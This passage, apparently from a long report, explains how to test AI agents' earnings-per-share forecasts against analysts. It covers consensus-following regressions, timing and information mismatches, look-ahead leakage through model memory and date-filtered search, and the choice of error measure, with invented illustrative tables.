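The first test needs only the forecasts and results. For each company the tester takes the consensus *c* at the moment of the agent's forecast *f*, and later the actual result *a*, and fits a line:

*a* − *c* = *α* + *β*(*f* − *c*) + error

The slope *β* measures how much of the agent's disagreement with the consensus turns out to be justified. If *β* is near 1, results average 5 cents above the consensus when the agent's forecast is 5 cents above it. A slope near 0 means that the disagreements are noise and the agent's accuracy comes from being near the consensus. Between 0 and 1, the agent has information but exaggerates it, as Bernhardt and colleagues found analysts do. Above 1, it has information but understates it. The constant *α* absorbs any general tendency of companies to beat forecasts, so adding a few cents to every forecast doesn't raise *β*.

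Here are two invented agents, with all figures in cents relative to the consensus.

| Company | Result | Agent Y's forecast | Agent Z's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | +6 | +1 | +12 |
| G | −4 | +1 | −8 |
| H | +2 | −1 | +4 |
| I | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| J | +4 | +1 | +8 |
| K | −6 | +1 | −12 |

Both agents match the analyst consensus on accuracy, missing by an average of 4 cents. But Agent Y's slope is 0, because its one-cent adjustments are unrelated to the actual surprises. Agent Z's slope is 0.5. It predicted the direction of every surprise correctly but doubled its size, so an investor who halved its disagreements with the consensus would have had perfect forecasts. Real data would be far messier, and six companies are too few to estimate a slope.

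Da and Huang ran an equivalent regression on the Estimize users, which gives a human comparison. Their estimates imply a slope of about 0.27 for blind forecasts and 0.54 for forecasts by users who could see the others' forecasts. Both groups exaggerated, but seeing the consensus reduced the exaggeration.

If an agent's forecast equals the consensus for every company, there is no slope to estimate, but the tester doesn't need one. A small slope doesn't prove copying, because an agent that never saw the consensus might have read the same filings as the analysts and arrived near their number with some random error.

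To find out whether the agent actually uses the consensus, the tester has to change it.

1. **Freeze the documents.** Give the agent a fixed set of files that includes the consensus, and turn off live search, or it may find the true figure elsewhere. Remove or change any other mention of analysts' estimates in the files.
2. **Make two false versions.** Raise the consensus by a small amount in one and lower it by the same amount in the other. The shift should be within the normal range of analysts' forecasts, so that nothing looks odd.
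3. **Run the agent on both versions**, several times each, and average the forecasts, because its answers vary from run to run.
4. **Divide the change in the forecast by the change in the consensus.** Suppose the true figure is $1.00. The agent forecasts $1.06 when the file says $1.05, and $0.98 when it says $0.95. Its forecast moved 8 cents for a 10-cent change, a follow rate of 0.8.
5. **Repeat over many companies**, then run the agent once more on the same files with no consensus at all.

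Some following is reasonable, because the consensus is usually a good forecast and ignoring it discards information. When Estimize revealed the other forecasts to users who had just made a blind one, the users moved about 53% of the way towards the consensus. So 0.8 is higher than the human figure of about 0.53, but 0 would be an odd target.

An agent with a follow rate of 0.8 and a slope near 1 starts from the analysts' number and improves it, which is worth paying for. An agent that ignores the consensus and has a slope of 0 is independent, but adds nothing for an investor who can already see the consensus. The follow rate matters most when someone proposes replacing analysts with the agent. Suppose the agent's average miss is 4.0 cents with the consensus in its files and 5.5 cents without it. An investor choosing a forecast today can expect the 4.0-cent average. A single bank that dismissed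 its analysts could probably expect the same, because other banks would keep publishing forecasts. If most banks dismissed their analysts, there would be no consensus, and the agent's average miss would be closer to 5.5 cents.

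## Matching the dates and the information

An agent that never looks at analysts' forecasts can still gain an unfair advantage by forecasting later than they do. If the analysts forecast in mid-August and the agent in mid-October, the agent can use any news from the months between, such as a cut in the company's guidance or the loss of a big customer. The tester therefore has to make both sides forecast at the same time, and then decide how to handle information that only one side can get.

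### The advantage of forecasting later

Bradshaw and colleagues compared analysts' earnings forecasts with those of a random walk, which repeats past earnings. The analysts were less accurate by 14 cents on a $100 share 23 months before the results, but more accurate by 3 cents at 21 months. The random walk used the same past earnings on both dates, while the analysts had two more months of news by the second.

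Brown, Hagerman and colleagues (1987), in *Security analyst superiority relative to univariate time-series models in forecasting quarterly earnings*, attributed analysts' lead over statistical models to what the paper calls a contemporaneous advantage and a timing advantage. Analysts had a contemporaneous advantage because they made better use of the information available when the model could first make its forecast. They had a timing advantage because they also used information that arrived between that date and the day they published. A contemporaneous advantage is evidence of skill or wider research, but a timing advantage mostly reflects a later forecast date. An AI agent can just as easily have a timing advantage over analysts.

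In an invented example, a vendor runs its agent on 9 October to forecast the results of five companies that will report at the end of the month. It compares the agent's forecasts with the analyst consensus from 10 August, perhaps because the last data file it bought has that date. A critic then collects the forecasts that analysts published between 2 and 8 October.

| Company | Consensus, 60 days old | Analysts' forecasts from the last week (mean) | AI agent | Reported EPS |
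|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | $1.20 | $1.14 | $1.13 | $1.10 |
| M | $0.80 | $0.84 | $0.85 | $0.88 |
| N | $2.10 | $2.05 | $2.06 | $2.02 |
| P | $0.50 | $0.51 | $0.52 | $0.47 |
| Q | $1.60 | $1.56 | $1.57 | $1.53 |
| **Average miss** | **7.2 cents** | **3.6 cents** | **3.8 cents** | |

The vendor can truthfully say that its agent's errors were 47% smaller than Wall Street's. The agent's lead over the old consensus is 7.2 − 3.8 = 3.4 cents, and it splits in the way Brown and colleagues' two advantages suggest:

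(7.2 − 3.6) + (3.6 − 3.8) = 3.6 − 0.2

The analysts themselves gained 3.6 cents by forecasting in October instead of August. The agent did slightly worse (−0.2) than people who forecast at about the same time, so the vendor's whole lead came from the difference in dates.

### Old forecasts inside the average

A consensus downloaded on 9 October can still contain many forecasts from August. O'Brien (1988), in *Analysts' Forecasts as Earnings Expectations*, found that the single most recent forecast was slightly more accurate than the mean of all the forecasts still in effect. Averaging normally reduces error, but this mean was less accurate because it included old forecasts.

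The formula for shared error in the section on herding shows when this happens. Suppose a forecast from last week typically misses by 4 cents and a two-month-old one by 5 cents, and that any two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The mean of ten old forecasts then typically misses by 4.5 cents, so one new forecast is more accurate. If the correlation were only 0.3, more of the old errors would cancel, and the mean of ten would typically miss by 3.0 cents, less than the new forecast. The tester can also average several new forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, the mean of three typically misses by about 3.7 cents, which is better than one new forecast or the mean of ten old ones.

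Discarding old forecasts also changes which analysts are in the baseline. Kim, Lobo and Song (2011), in *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability*, studied 242,701 revisions of quarterly forecasts from 1990 to 2009. They found that analysts with traits Clement had linked to greater accuracy, such as experience and working at a large broker, tended to revise later in the quarter.

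These analysts might therefore have looked skilled only because they waited. To check, Kim and colleagues subtracted the error of the consensus just before each analyst's revision from the analyst's own error. The kinds of analysts who revise late still did better on this measure. The forecasts that remain after a tester drops the old ones therefore probably come from analysts who are more skilled as well as better informed. An agent that matches these forecasts has outperformed the average analyst.

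### Fixing the moment

If the baseline is a single analyst, the tester can run the agent once for each of the analyst's forecasts, giving it only documents that predate the forecast. The proposed test of Agent X against Firm A works this way. A consensus combines forecasts from many dates, so it needs a longer procedure.

1. **Set the forecast moment by a rule.** "4 p.m. New York time on the 45th trading day after the previous results" would do, and everyone can work out the date months ahead. The last two weeks before results are a poor choice. Kim and colleagues cite evidence from Stickel (1989) that analysts avoid revising in that period, so even their newest forecasts are likely to be old, while the agent's would be hours old.
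2. **Take each analyst's latest forecast as of that moment.** Use the date on which the analyst announced it, because the database may have recorded it days later.
3. **Drop the stale ones.** Remove any forecast that predates the company's latest results, guidance or profit warning, and any that is more than 30 days old. The common 90-day limit would have kept every forecast from the 10 August consensus that was up to a month old on that day.
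4. **Adjust for age if too few survive.** Suppose an analyst forecast $1.20 for company L on 10 August and has been silent since. Four colleagues who also had forecasts then have changed them by −5, −7, −4 and −8 cents, an average of −6. The tester moves the silent analyst's forecast to $1.14. This keeps the analyst's opinion relative to colleagues and removes the effect of the missing news.
5. **Give the agent only what was public at that moment.** A filing that appeared at 4:05 p.m. is too late. Figures should be as first published, because companies restate their accounts and databases then overwrite the old numbers. (Keeping later information out of the model's memory and its searches takes separate checks.)
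6. **Publish the age of the forecasts.** A median age of 6 days in the baseline means something very different from a median of 50.

Step 4 can go wrong when an analyst has looked at the news and decided that $1.20 is still right. If the database records when analysts last confirmed their forecasts, the tester should count a forecast confirmed last week as new and leave it alone.

A tester could use Kim and colleagues' measure as a shortcut, subtracting the error of the standing consensus from the agent's error on whatever date the agent forecasts. This corrects only for news already reflected in the consensus. On the morning after a profit warning, hardly any analyst has updated, so whoever forecasts first looks very skilled because the consensus is out of date.

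A test run at a single date also covers only one kind of work. A day or two after a company reports results, everyone has the same new documents, so the test mainly measures how well each side interprets them. A month later, it also measures how much each side has found out since. A tester who can run both tests should report them separately, because an agent might do well on the first and badly on the second.

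### GPT-4 and the analysts after earnings releases

Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, tried to put a model and the analysts in roughly the same position. The December 2024 version of the paper used 6,848 earnings press releases from 1,000 randomly chosen companies, covering the four quarters before and the four after April 2023, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model read each release along with recent balance sheets and income statements, then forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter.

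Li and colleagues took the analyst consensus for GAAP EPS from the first I/B/E/S snapshot after the release, so analysts could use the release too. But the information is still only loosely matched. I/B/E/S takes these snapshots monthly, so some analysts also had the conference call and days or weeks of extra news. Others may not have updated their forecasts since before the release, which would make the consensus easier to beat.

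GPT-4's average error was 4.8% of the share price, compared with 3.2% for the analysts. The median errors were much smaller, at 0.8% and 0.4%, because forecasts for a minority of companies were very far off. GPT-4 correctly predicted whether earnings would rise or fall 49.3% of the time, about the same as random guessing, while the analysts were right 71.1% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to GPT-4's lack of access to managers, new data and analysts' private insights. The files they gave it also left out the income statement for the quarter a year before the one being forecast, which every analyst had and even the simplest seasonal forecast uses. They contained income statements for only the latest quarter and the two before it. For example, when a retailer reported its August-to-October results, GPT-4 had to forecast the Christmas quarter without the figures for the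 previous Christmas.

GPT-4 also misused information it had. The paper prints one full answer, about the medical device company SI-BONE. GPT-4 expected the company's quarterly loss of $11.1 million to shrink by 5%, but multiplied it by 1.05 and got a larger loss of $11.7 million. A current model would be much less likely to make that mistake. The paper's accuracy figures come from a 2023 model working from a short file, which is very different from an agent that runs its own calculations and searches for missing figures.

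The model's background knowledge also became more out of date during the test. The gap between GPT-4 and the analysts averaged 1.5 percentage points over the four quarters after the knowledge cutoff and reached 2.1 in the last. Only the fourth quarter's rise was statistically detectable, so this is weak evidence that the gap grows with time since the cutoff. The likely reason for the wider gap is that analysts had followed each company all year, while the model had only the latest release as a source on what had changed. A tester who wants to match the information should put the past year's releases, transcripts and news in the agent's file, or let it search for them up to the forecast moment.

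Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's non-GAAP forecasts with the analysts' street forecasts. The gap was smaller, at about one percentage point, but GPT-4 gave no non-GAAP forecast for 1,540 of the 6,848 releases. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4's adjustments may not match those behind the I/B/E/S street figures.

The file may be part of the cause here as well. Li and colleagues had removed the financial tables from the releases, and companies usually list the one-off items they exclude in those tables. The analysts could read the complete releases.

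### Information that only one side can get

A tester with enough money can remove some of the differences in information. Analysts' employers buy industry databases, card-spending figures and counts of app downloads, and the tester can buy many of the same feeds for the agent if the licenses allow it. The agent has advantages too, since it can read every transcript from a company's suppliers and rivals in a few minutes.

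Conversations with managers leave no document to copy. In the United States, Regulation Fair Disclosure has since 2000 barred companies from giving important information to selected analysts before releasing it to everyone else. But private meetings remain legal, and an analyst can learn something from how a finance chief answers a routine question.

Lee (2014) read more than 3,700 analysts' reports and found that analysts add more value by discovering private information than by interpreting public news. This suggests that a test confined to public documents leaves out the more valuable part of their work. However, the finding is about the value of the reports, and EPS forecasts may depend less on private information than the rest of the report does.

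One way to deal with the difference in information is to recruit analysts, give them the same file as the agent, and forbid calls and outside data. This would show whether the agent or the analysts read the file better. But it costs far more than downloading published forecasts, and analysts who cover the company can't forget what they have already learned from talking to its chief executive. Analysts who don't cover the company would avoid that problem, but they also lack the company-specific experience that seems to make some analysts accurate.

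The cheaper way is to use the published forecasts and disclose the difference in information. The claim is then that the agent, using only public documents, came within the margin of analysts who could also talk to managers and use paid data. An investor choosing which forecast to buy will care more about this result, because nobody sells forecasts by analysts restricted to public documents.

How much a declared gap matters depends on who won. If the agent had less information and still matched the analysts, the gap makes the result stronger. If it had less and lost, as GPT-4 did, the test cannot separate poor reasoning from missing information. Wang and colleagues' models fell short despite having newer information, which counts clearly against them. The vendor in the October example had newer information than the August consensus, so its win is not evidence of better analysis.

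## Keeping the answers out of the AI's memory and searches

Suppose a tester asks an AI agent to forecast a company's results as of mid-October 2023 and gives it only documents from before that date. If the agent runs on a model built in 2026, the model's training text probably included the results the company later reported. The agent can also find later information through a web search during the test. Both are forms of leakage, or look-ahead bias. Analysts who published forecasts in October 2023 did not have this information, so leakage gives the agent an unfair advantage.

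### Answers in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large collection of text, which contains little or nothing from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The collection includes news stories about company results, so the model can learn those results too.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's recall of economic and financial figures by giving it only the name of each figure and the date. For dates before its October 2023 knowledge cutoff, the model gave the exact level of the S&P 500 on certain days, unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point, and precise quarterly growth figures. It also recalled individual share prices, especially for prominent companies and recent years, which are the ones most tests of AI analysts use. The researchers found no recall for dates after the cutoff.

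Telling GPT-4o to ignore later information did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, which it has done about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before the 2010 limit and 98.0% of quarters after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

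Masking, which replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders, also failed. The researchers masked the transcript of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, including all its numbers. Only generic talk of order backlogs, a delayed shipment and a change in the tax laws remained, but GPT-4o still named the company, quarter and year. Across many masked transcripts, it identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of the calls by each of the seven largest US technology companies.

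A transcript that hides the company can still reveal the year. If that year is 2020, a model trained on later news has information about what happened next to hotels and makers of video-call software.

A good score on past data is hard to interpret. The tester wants to know what the model would have forecast if its developers had trained it the same way, but only on text from before the forecast date. The actual model was also trained on later text. When that text includes the outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or from recall, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the two can't be distinguished from the model's answers alone. They add that a poor forecast isn't conclusive either, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't have the answer. The same problem affects a model retrained to "forget" later events.

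A leak would normally raise an agent's score, so possible leakage casts more doubt on a win than on a loss. For example, most of the filings in Wang and colleagues' study predate the models' knowledge cutoffs, which makes it more telling that the models did not consistently beat analysts.

Some tasks are much safer to test on past data than others. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened afterwards. It would not change if the task were copying a revenue figure out of a filing. It would change if the task were judging the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market, because a reader who knows about the 2008 crash will find the article more worrying. Earnings forecasts are the least safe, because the analyst would already know the actual earnings.

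### Checking whether recall helped

The easiest check is to turn off search, provide no documents, and ask the model what earnings per share each company in the test reported for each quarter. If the analysts' forecasts were typically off by 4 cents and the model's recalled figures are off by 1, the tester should throw out the results for those quarters. Poor recall doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized the answers, because another prompt might draw out more of them.

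Events that nobody could have predicted provide another check. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* used this idea and found bias when models predicted companies' risk factors from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that Meta's Llama models listed Covid-19 among companies' risks for periods before the pandemic. In an earnings test, the tester could collect quarters hit by shocks such as factory fires and sudden deaths of founders. If the agent's forecasts dated before the shocks are repeatedly lower than the analysts', it probably has information from after the shocks.

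Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test for this problem statistically by checking whether a model's forecasts are more accurate when the text it receives is more likely to have been in its training data.

To estimate that likelihood, they look at the probability the model gives to each word of the text, based on the words before it. Common words such as "the" get high probabilities in any text, so the researchers use only the 20% of words with the lowest probabilities. The geometric mean of these is the text's "lookahead propensity". Suppose a headline has ten words and the model gives the two least expected ones probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The score is √(0.01 × 0.04) = 0.02. If the headline had been in the training data, the two probabilities might be 0.16 and 0.25, for a score of 0.20. The researchers then fit a line that in simplified form is:

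*outcome* = *a* + *b* × *forecast* + *c* × (*forecast* × *propensity*) + error

If *c* is positive, the forecasts predict better on familiar text, which is the sign of a leak.

Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.3 to predict next-day share returns from news headlines and company investment from earnings calls, and found leakage in both. According to ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), slides on the paper from an Asian finance research network, an increase of one standard deviation in propensity strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32% for returns and 12% for investment. The paper's January 2026 draft had given 37% and 19%. In periods after a model's knowledge cutoff, the effect was no longer detectable, but the forecasts still had some predictive power, so leakage explains only part of their accuracy.

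The propensity score is a rough detector. In the tests that Gao and colleagues cite, it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also requires the probability of every input word, which anyone can compute for a downloadable model such as Llama but makers of closed models seldom reveal. In an earnings test, familiar documents may also come from large, stable companies whose profits are easier to forecast.

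The analysts' errors can help with that last problem. In an invented example, a tester sorts companies into thirds by how familiar their documents are to the agent's model.

| Familiarity of the documents | Agent's average miss | Analysts' average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 5.6 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Middle third | 4.6 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Highest third | 3.0 cents | 4.3 cents |
| **All companies** | **4.4 cents** | **4.4 cents** |

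The agent and the analysts tied overall, but on companies that the training text barely covered, the agent's error was more than a cent larger than the analysts'. The agent's error nearly halved between the third of companies with the least coverage and the third with the most. The analysts did almost equally well on all three groups, so the familiar companies weren't much easier. The agent most likely did better on them because it recalled the answers.

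### Answers in the search results

An agent with a search tool can find the answers even if its model has never encountered them. Testers who run an agent on past dates often use a search engine's date filter to block pages published after those dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such filters work.

They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for each one, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question, and a language model scored each page for information from after that day. A third of the pages contained some. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer, and for 71%, at least one page gave a major hint or the answer. DuckDuckGo's date filter did worse, at 55% and 81%. When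 two people scored 134 of the pages, the model gave the same score 76% of the time.

Later information got past the filters in four main ways:

- **Updated pages.** A page tracking missile launches, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** A 2016 article about North Korea had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
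- **Missing events.** One question asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. A timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 showed no war.

Company research has equivalents of all four. For example, a share-price page always shows the latest EPS, and a page with a news article from July may also show a headline about October's results. Company results also appear on many pages, so a test of earnings forecasts could easily leak more than El Lahib and colleagues' questions did.

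The researchers then measured how much the leaks helped. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b give probabilities for 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't answer from memory. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

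The model scored 0.244 with no documents (lower is better) and 0.242 with only the pages that contained no later information, so searching without leaks barely improved its forecasts. With only the pages that contained major hints or the answer, it scored 0.108. Comparing just the first and last scores would wrongly suggest that search made the model a much better forecaster.

That experiment shows the effect at its strongest, because the researchers chose questions with a leaked answer and gave the model only the leaky pages. For a rough estimate across a whole test, suppose leaks help only on the 41% of questions where a page revealed the answer. The score would then be 0.41 × 0.108 + 0.59 × 0.242, or about 0.19, compared with 0.242 without leaks. An improvement of that size could still be enough for a model to beat human forecasters it would otherwise lose to.

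Searches leak less when the cutoff date is more recent. Of the pages Google returned, 46% contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

A tester can catch the worst cases by saving every page the agent opens and searching the saved text for the reported EPS. This would miss many hints. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, 30% of the questions had a page with a major hint but none that gave the answer.

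### GPT-4's 60% against the analysts' 53%

*Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2024) makes the best-known claim that a language model beats analysts. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 companies' financial statements and asked whether earnings would go up or down. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?*, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time, against 53% for the analyst consensus. Analysts' forecasts were available for 3,152 companies from 1983 to 2021. The first versions of GPT-4 had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so nearly all the outcomes in the comparison predate it.

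Kim and colleagues argued that GPT-4's predictions did not come from memory of its training data. They had anonymized the statements and put them in a standard format, so the model could not simply look up a company by name. They also found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as a specialized machine learning model trained for the task. This supports their argument, because the specialized model had no memory of the news and reached a similar score from the numbers alone, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 did the same.

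The masking experiments of Lopez-Lira and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they removed the numbers from transcripts and kept the words, while Kim and colleagues did the reverse. A column of figures is probably harder to recognize than an executive's remarks, and most of the 15,401 companies are obscure. But exact revenue and debt figures could identify a company, and a sudden collapse in sales may hint at the year.

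Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2025) disputes the wider research reporting superhuman AI performance in accounting and finance. In his experiments, language models were extremely poor at numerical reasoning, and commercial models had significant look-ahead bias. That bias may explain much of their apparent predictive ability. If GPT-4 couldn't handle numbers reliably, it is odd that it could predict a company's future from them. One possible explanation is that the direction of earnings depends mostly on rough patterns, such as unusually high profits falling back, which need little arithmetic.

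Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe another experiment that tests this more directly. When researchers altered the figures in financial statements, the models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing. If the changes were too small to alter a sensible analyst's forecast, the models must have been relying on something other than analysis, which the researchers suspected was memory.

Nikolaev withdrew the latest version of the paper on 20 February 2025. The public record of the November 2024 version notes the withdrawal but gives no reason. A notice on the three economists' policy brief about the research, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, says it was "temporarily withdrawn for revision" at the author's request.

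In October 2025 Nikolaev also withdrew a different paper by the same three economists, *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), about ChatGPT's summaries of company reports. He did explain that withdrawal, saying that a co-author had tried to reproduce key results and could not support the findings. The same thing did not necessarily happen with the analyst paper.

The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence for any claim about AI and analysts, whatever the reason for the withdrawal. The best way to check it is to rerun the experiment on results published after a model's knowledge cutoff. The closest existing evidence is the study by Li, Tu and Zhou. Half of its quarters came after the model's cutoff, and GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the direction of earnings. But the study used quarterly results and incomplete files, so it doesn't show that the 60% figure is wrong.

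### A leak without a language model

Ordinary statistical models have no memory of the news and can't search the web, but they can still receive later information through the tester's own data. For example, van Binsbergen and colleagues reported that shares with the least inflated forecasts earned far more than those with the most inflated. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa later found a look-ahead bias in the study, and the result disappeared when they removed it.

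The trading result is therefore no longer good evidence that investors fail to correct for analysts' optimism. The random forest's 6% lead over the consensus in squared error also needs rechecking, since it comes from the same study's model. The finding that the consensus was too high on average doesn't depend on the random forest, because it comes only from comparing published forecasts with reported earnings.

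Later results can easily leak into a model's training data. If a tester retrains a model as of March 2010, the database row for a February forecast may also contain the result the company announced in April, so the model must not learn from that row yet. Restated accounts cause a similar problem because they include later corrections.

To check for leaks, the tester deletes everything dated after March 2010 from a copy of the data, restores revised figures to their original values, and reruns the whole program. If the forecasts for March 2010 change at all, the first run used later information.

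### What each remedy stops and what it costs

Some remedies keep answers out of only the AI's memory or only its searches, so a test of a searching agent on past dates needs at least two of them.

| Remedy | Route it addresses | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to ignore later information | Memory and search | Close to none | Free |
| Masking names, dates and figures | Memory | Weak, especially for famous companies | Cheap, but removes information that a forecast may need |
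| Testing only after the knowledge cutoff | Memory | Strong with enough results | Few quarters to test |
| Dated model, trained only on text up to a given date | Memory | Strong if the dates of the text are right | Very high for a large model |
| Frozen web snapshots | Search | Strong, though the ranking of pages can leak | Someone must have saved the pages at the time |
| Forward test | Memory and search | Strongest | Months of waiting |

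An instruction to the AI is easy to add and does no harm, but a test that relies on instructions alone can still leak answers through the AI's memory or its searches. Haque and colleagues' test of AI-written reports relied on an instruction alone to enforce its date limit.

Masking is awkward for earnings forecasts because the agent needs the numbers. A tester can hide the exact amounts by multiplying every figure in a company's accounts by the same secret number, which preserves their ratios. The tester then converts the forecast back. The evidence on masking is mixed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite one study in which masked text predicted returns about as well as the original, and another in which masked headlines did better, perhaps because the model's general knowledge of a company had interfered with its predictions.

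Testing after the cutoff removes the memory problem, but it often leaves too little data. Suppose a model correctly predicted the direction of earnings in 60% of 15,000 cases from before the cutoff, then got 55 right out of 100 later cases used as a check. Luck typically moves a score on 100 cases by about five points, so 55 is consistent with both 60% accuracy and guessing. This is why Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject small post-cutoff samples as a check on a larger contaminated one. With 1,000 independent cases, luck would typically move the score by only 1.6 points, little enough to tell 60% from 50%. But the model's maker may well have replaced it by the time that many results have come out.

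Dated models offer many more years to test. Gao and colleagues describe ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which other researchers trained on data available up to the end of each year. With these models, they found only modest look-ahead bias in an earlier study of news and share returns, so leakage isn't always a large problem. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) found that standard models' trading gains shrank outside the period their training covered, while dated models' gains held steady. However, ChronoGPT has only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than even the small models in Wang and colleagues' study, and Gao and colleagues consider it too expensive to retrain today's large models year by year. Testing a dated model also doesn't measure the performance of the agent a customer can buy.

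Frozen snapshots are copies of web pages saved before the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues recommend them but did not test them. They describe a system by the company FutureSearch that ranks pages with live Google search, then shows the agent only pages it has saved. The ranking can still reveal the outcome. If a tester searches for retailers with accounting problems in early 2024, today's ranking may list the retailer that investigators later caught first.

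A test on past results that combines snapshots with a post-cutoff period is probably good enough for a vendor comparing versions of its own agent. For a public claim to match analysts, a forward test is safer, because the agent records its forecast before the company reports. The result isn't yet in the training data or on any web page, and the tester doesn't have to trust the model's stated cutoff.

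The proposed test of Agent X against Firm A is a forward test, but it requires the agent to forecast on the day Firm A's analyst publishes the last report before the results, and nobody can tell on that day that the report will be the last. A tester who waits to find out would have to run the agent after the results are public. The claim should instead require the agent to forecast on the day of every report by Firm A's analyst, and count only its last forecast before the results. Someone other than the vendor should hold the forecasts until the results are published.

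## Scoring forecasts and testing for a match

After the companies report their results, the tester has two sets of forecast errors, one for the agent and one for the analysts. The choice of error measure can determine which set looks better. The length of the test matters as much, because a few quarters of results may not be enough to tell a good agent from a poor one.

### Four ways to measure a miss

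Let *f* be a forecast of earnings per share, *a* the reported figure and *p* the share price. Studies of analysts mostly use these measures:

- Absolute error is |*f* − *a*|, the miss in cents.
- Price-scaled error is |*f* − *a*| ÷ *p*, the miss as a share of what an investor pays for the stock.
- Percentage error is |*f* − *a*| ÷ |*a*|, the miss as a share of actual earnings.
- Relative error, which Clement used in 1999 to compare analysts, is (*e* − *ē*) ÷ *ē*. Here *e* is the forecaster's own absolute error and *ē* is the average absolute error of the analysts covering that company in that quarter. A score of −0.2 means a miss 20% smaller than the average analyst's.

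In an invented test, an agent and a group of analysts forecast three companies. Company S roughly broke even.

| Company | Share price | Reported EPS | Agent's miss | Average analyst's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | $500 | $5.00 | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| S | $100 | $0.02 | 3 cents | 4 cents |
| T | $10 | $0.20 | 8 cents | 4 cents |

The winner changes with every row of the results:

| Measure, averaged over the three companies | Agent | Average analyst | More accurate |
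|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 8.7 cents | 9.3 cents | Agent |
| Price-scaled error | 0.29% | 0.16% | Analysts |
| Percentage error | 64% | 75% | Agent |
| Clement's relative error | +0.17 | 0 | Analysts |

Each of the first three averages depends mostly on one company. The average in cents depends mostly on R because its shares are expensive, the price-scaled average on T because its shares are cheap, and the percentage average on S because it earned almost nothing. Clement's measure gives the companies equal weight. The agent's misses were a quarter smaller than the analysts' on R and S but twice as large on T, so it does slightly worse overall on this measure.

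Percentage error becomes very large when actual earnings are near zero, and it is undefined when they are exactly zero. If S had earned a fifth of a cent, the analysts' 4-cent miss would have been a 2,000% error. SMAPE, the symmetric version in the proposed test of Agent X against Firm A, divides by the average size of the forecast and the result, so it can never exceed 200%. But it can score equal misses differently. Forecasts of 5 cents and −1 cent for S both miss by 3 cents, but the first scores 86% and the second 200%. The tester should therefore write a rule for companies near break-even before the test starts, using only their earlier earnings to decide which companies it covers.

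Clement's measure has a similar weakness when analysts are almost exactly right. If their average miss is 0.2 cents, an agent that misses by 2 cents scores +9, and one such company can outweigh a hundred others. Setting a floor of one cent for *ē* prevents this.

Error in cents is a poor main measure for a mixed group of companies. A ten-for-one stock split reduces a company's later misses in cents by 90% without making the company any easier to forecast. Price-scaled error suits an investor who wants to know how much a miss matters to the value of a holding. Clement's measure is usually better for comparing skill, because it adjusts for how hard each company was to forecast that quarter. The tester should name one main measure in advance and publish the others beside it.

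### Counting wins

The agent in the example could also claim that it beat the analysts on two companies out of three, but a count of wins doesn't measure how large each win was. Suppose an agent is 1 cent closer than the analysts on 80 companies and 20 cents further away on the other 20. It has won 80% of the time, yet its average miss is 3.2 cents larger than theirs.

The same thing can happen with real forecasts. When Wang and colleagues had their models adjust the consensus, the win rate against the median analyst barely changed, but the average error grew.

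One advantage of win counts is that a single extreme result can't dominate them. If an agent wins on most companies but has the larger average error, it probably makes a few very bad forecasts, and the tester should look at those one by one.

### Gemini and the Polish companies

In a comparison of earnings forecasts for Polish companies, the winner depended on the error measure. Only about a fifth of listed Polish companies have analysts following them, so a cheap automatic forecast would be useful there. *Beating the Machine* (Kuryłek, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and now old model, with the seasonal random walk, which repeats the earnings per share (EPS) from the same quarter a year earlier. Gemini forecast EPS one year ahead for each of 267 companies, using past EPS, official company announcements from five quarters and some worked examples.

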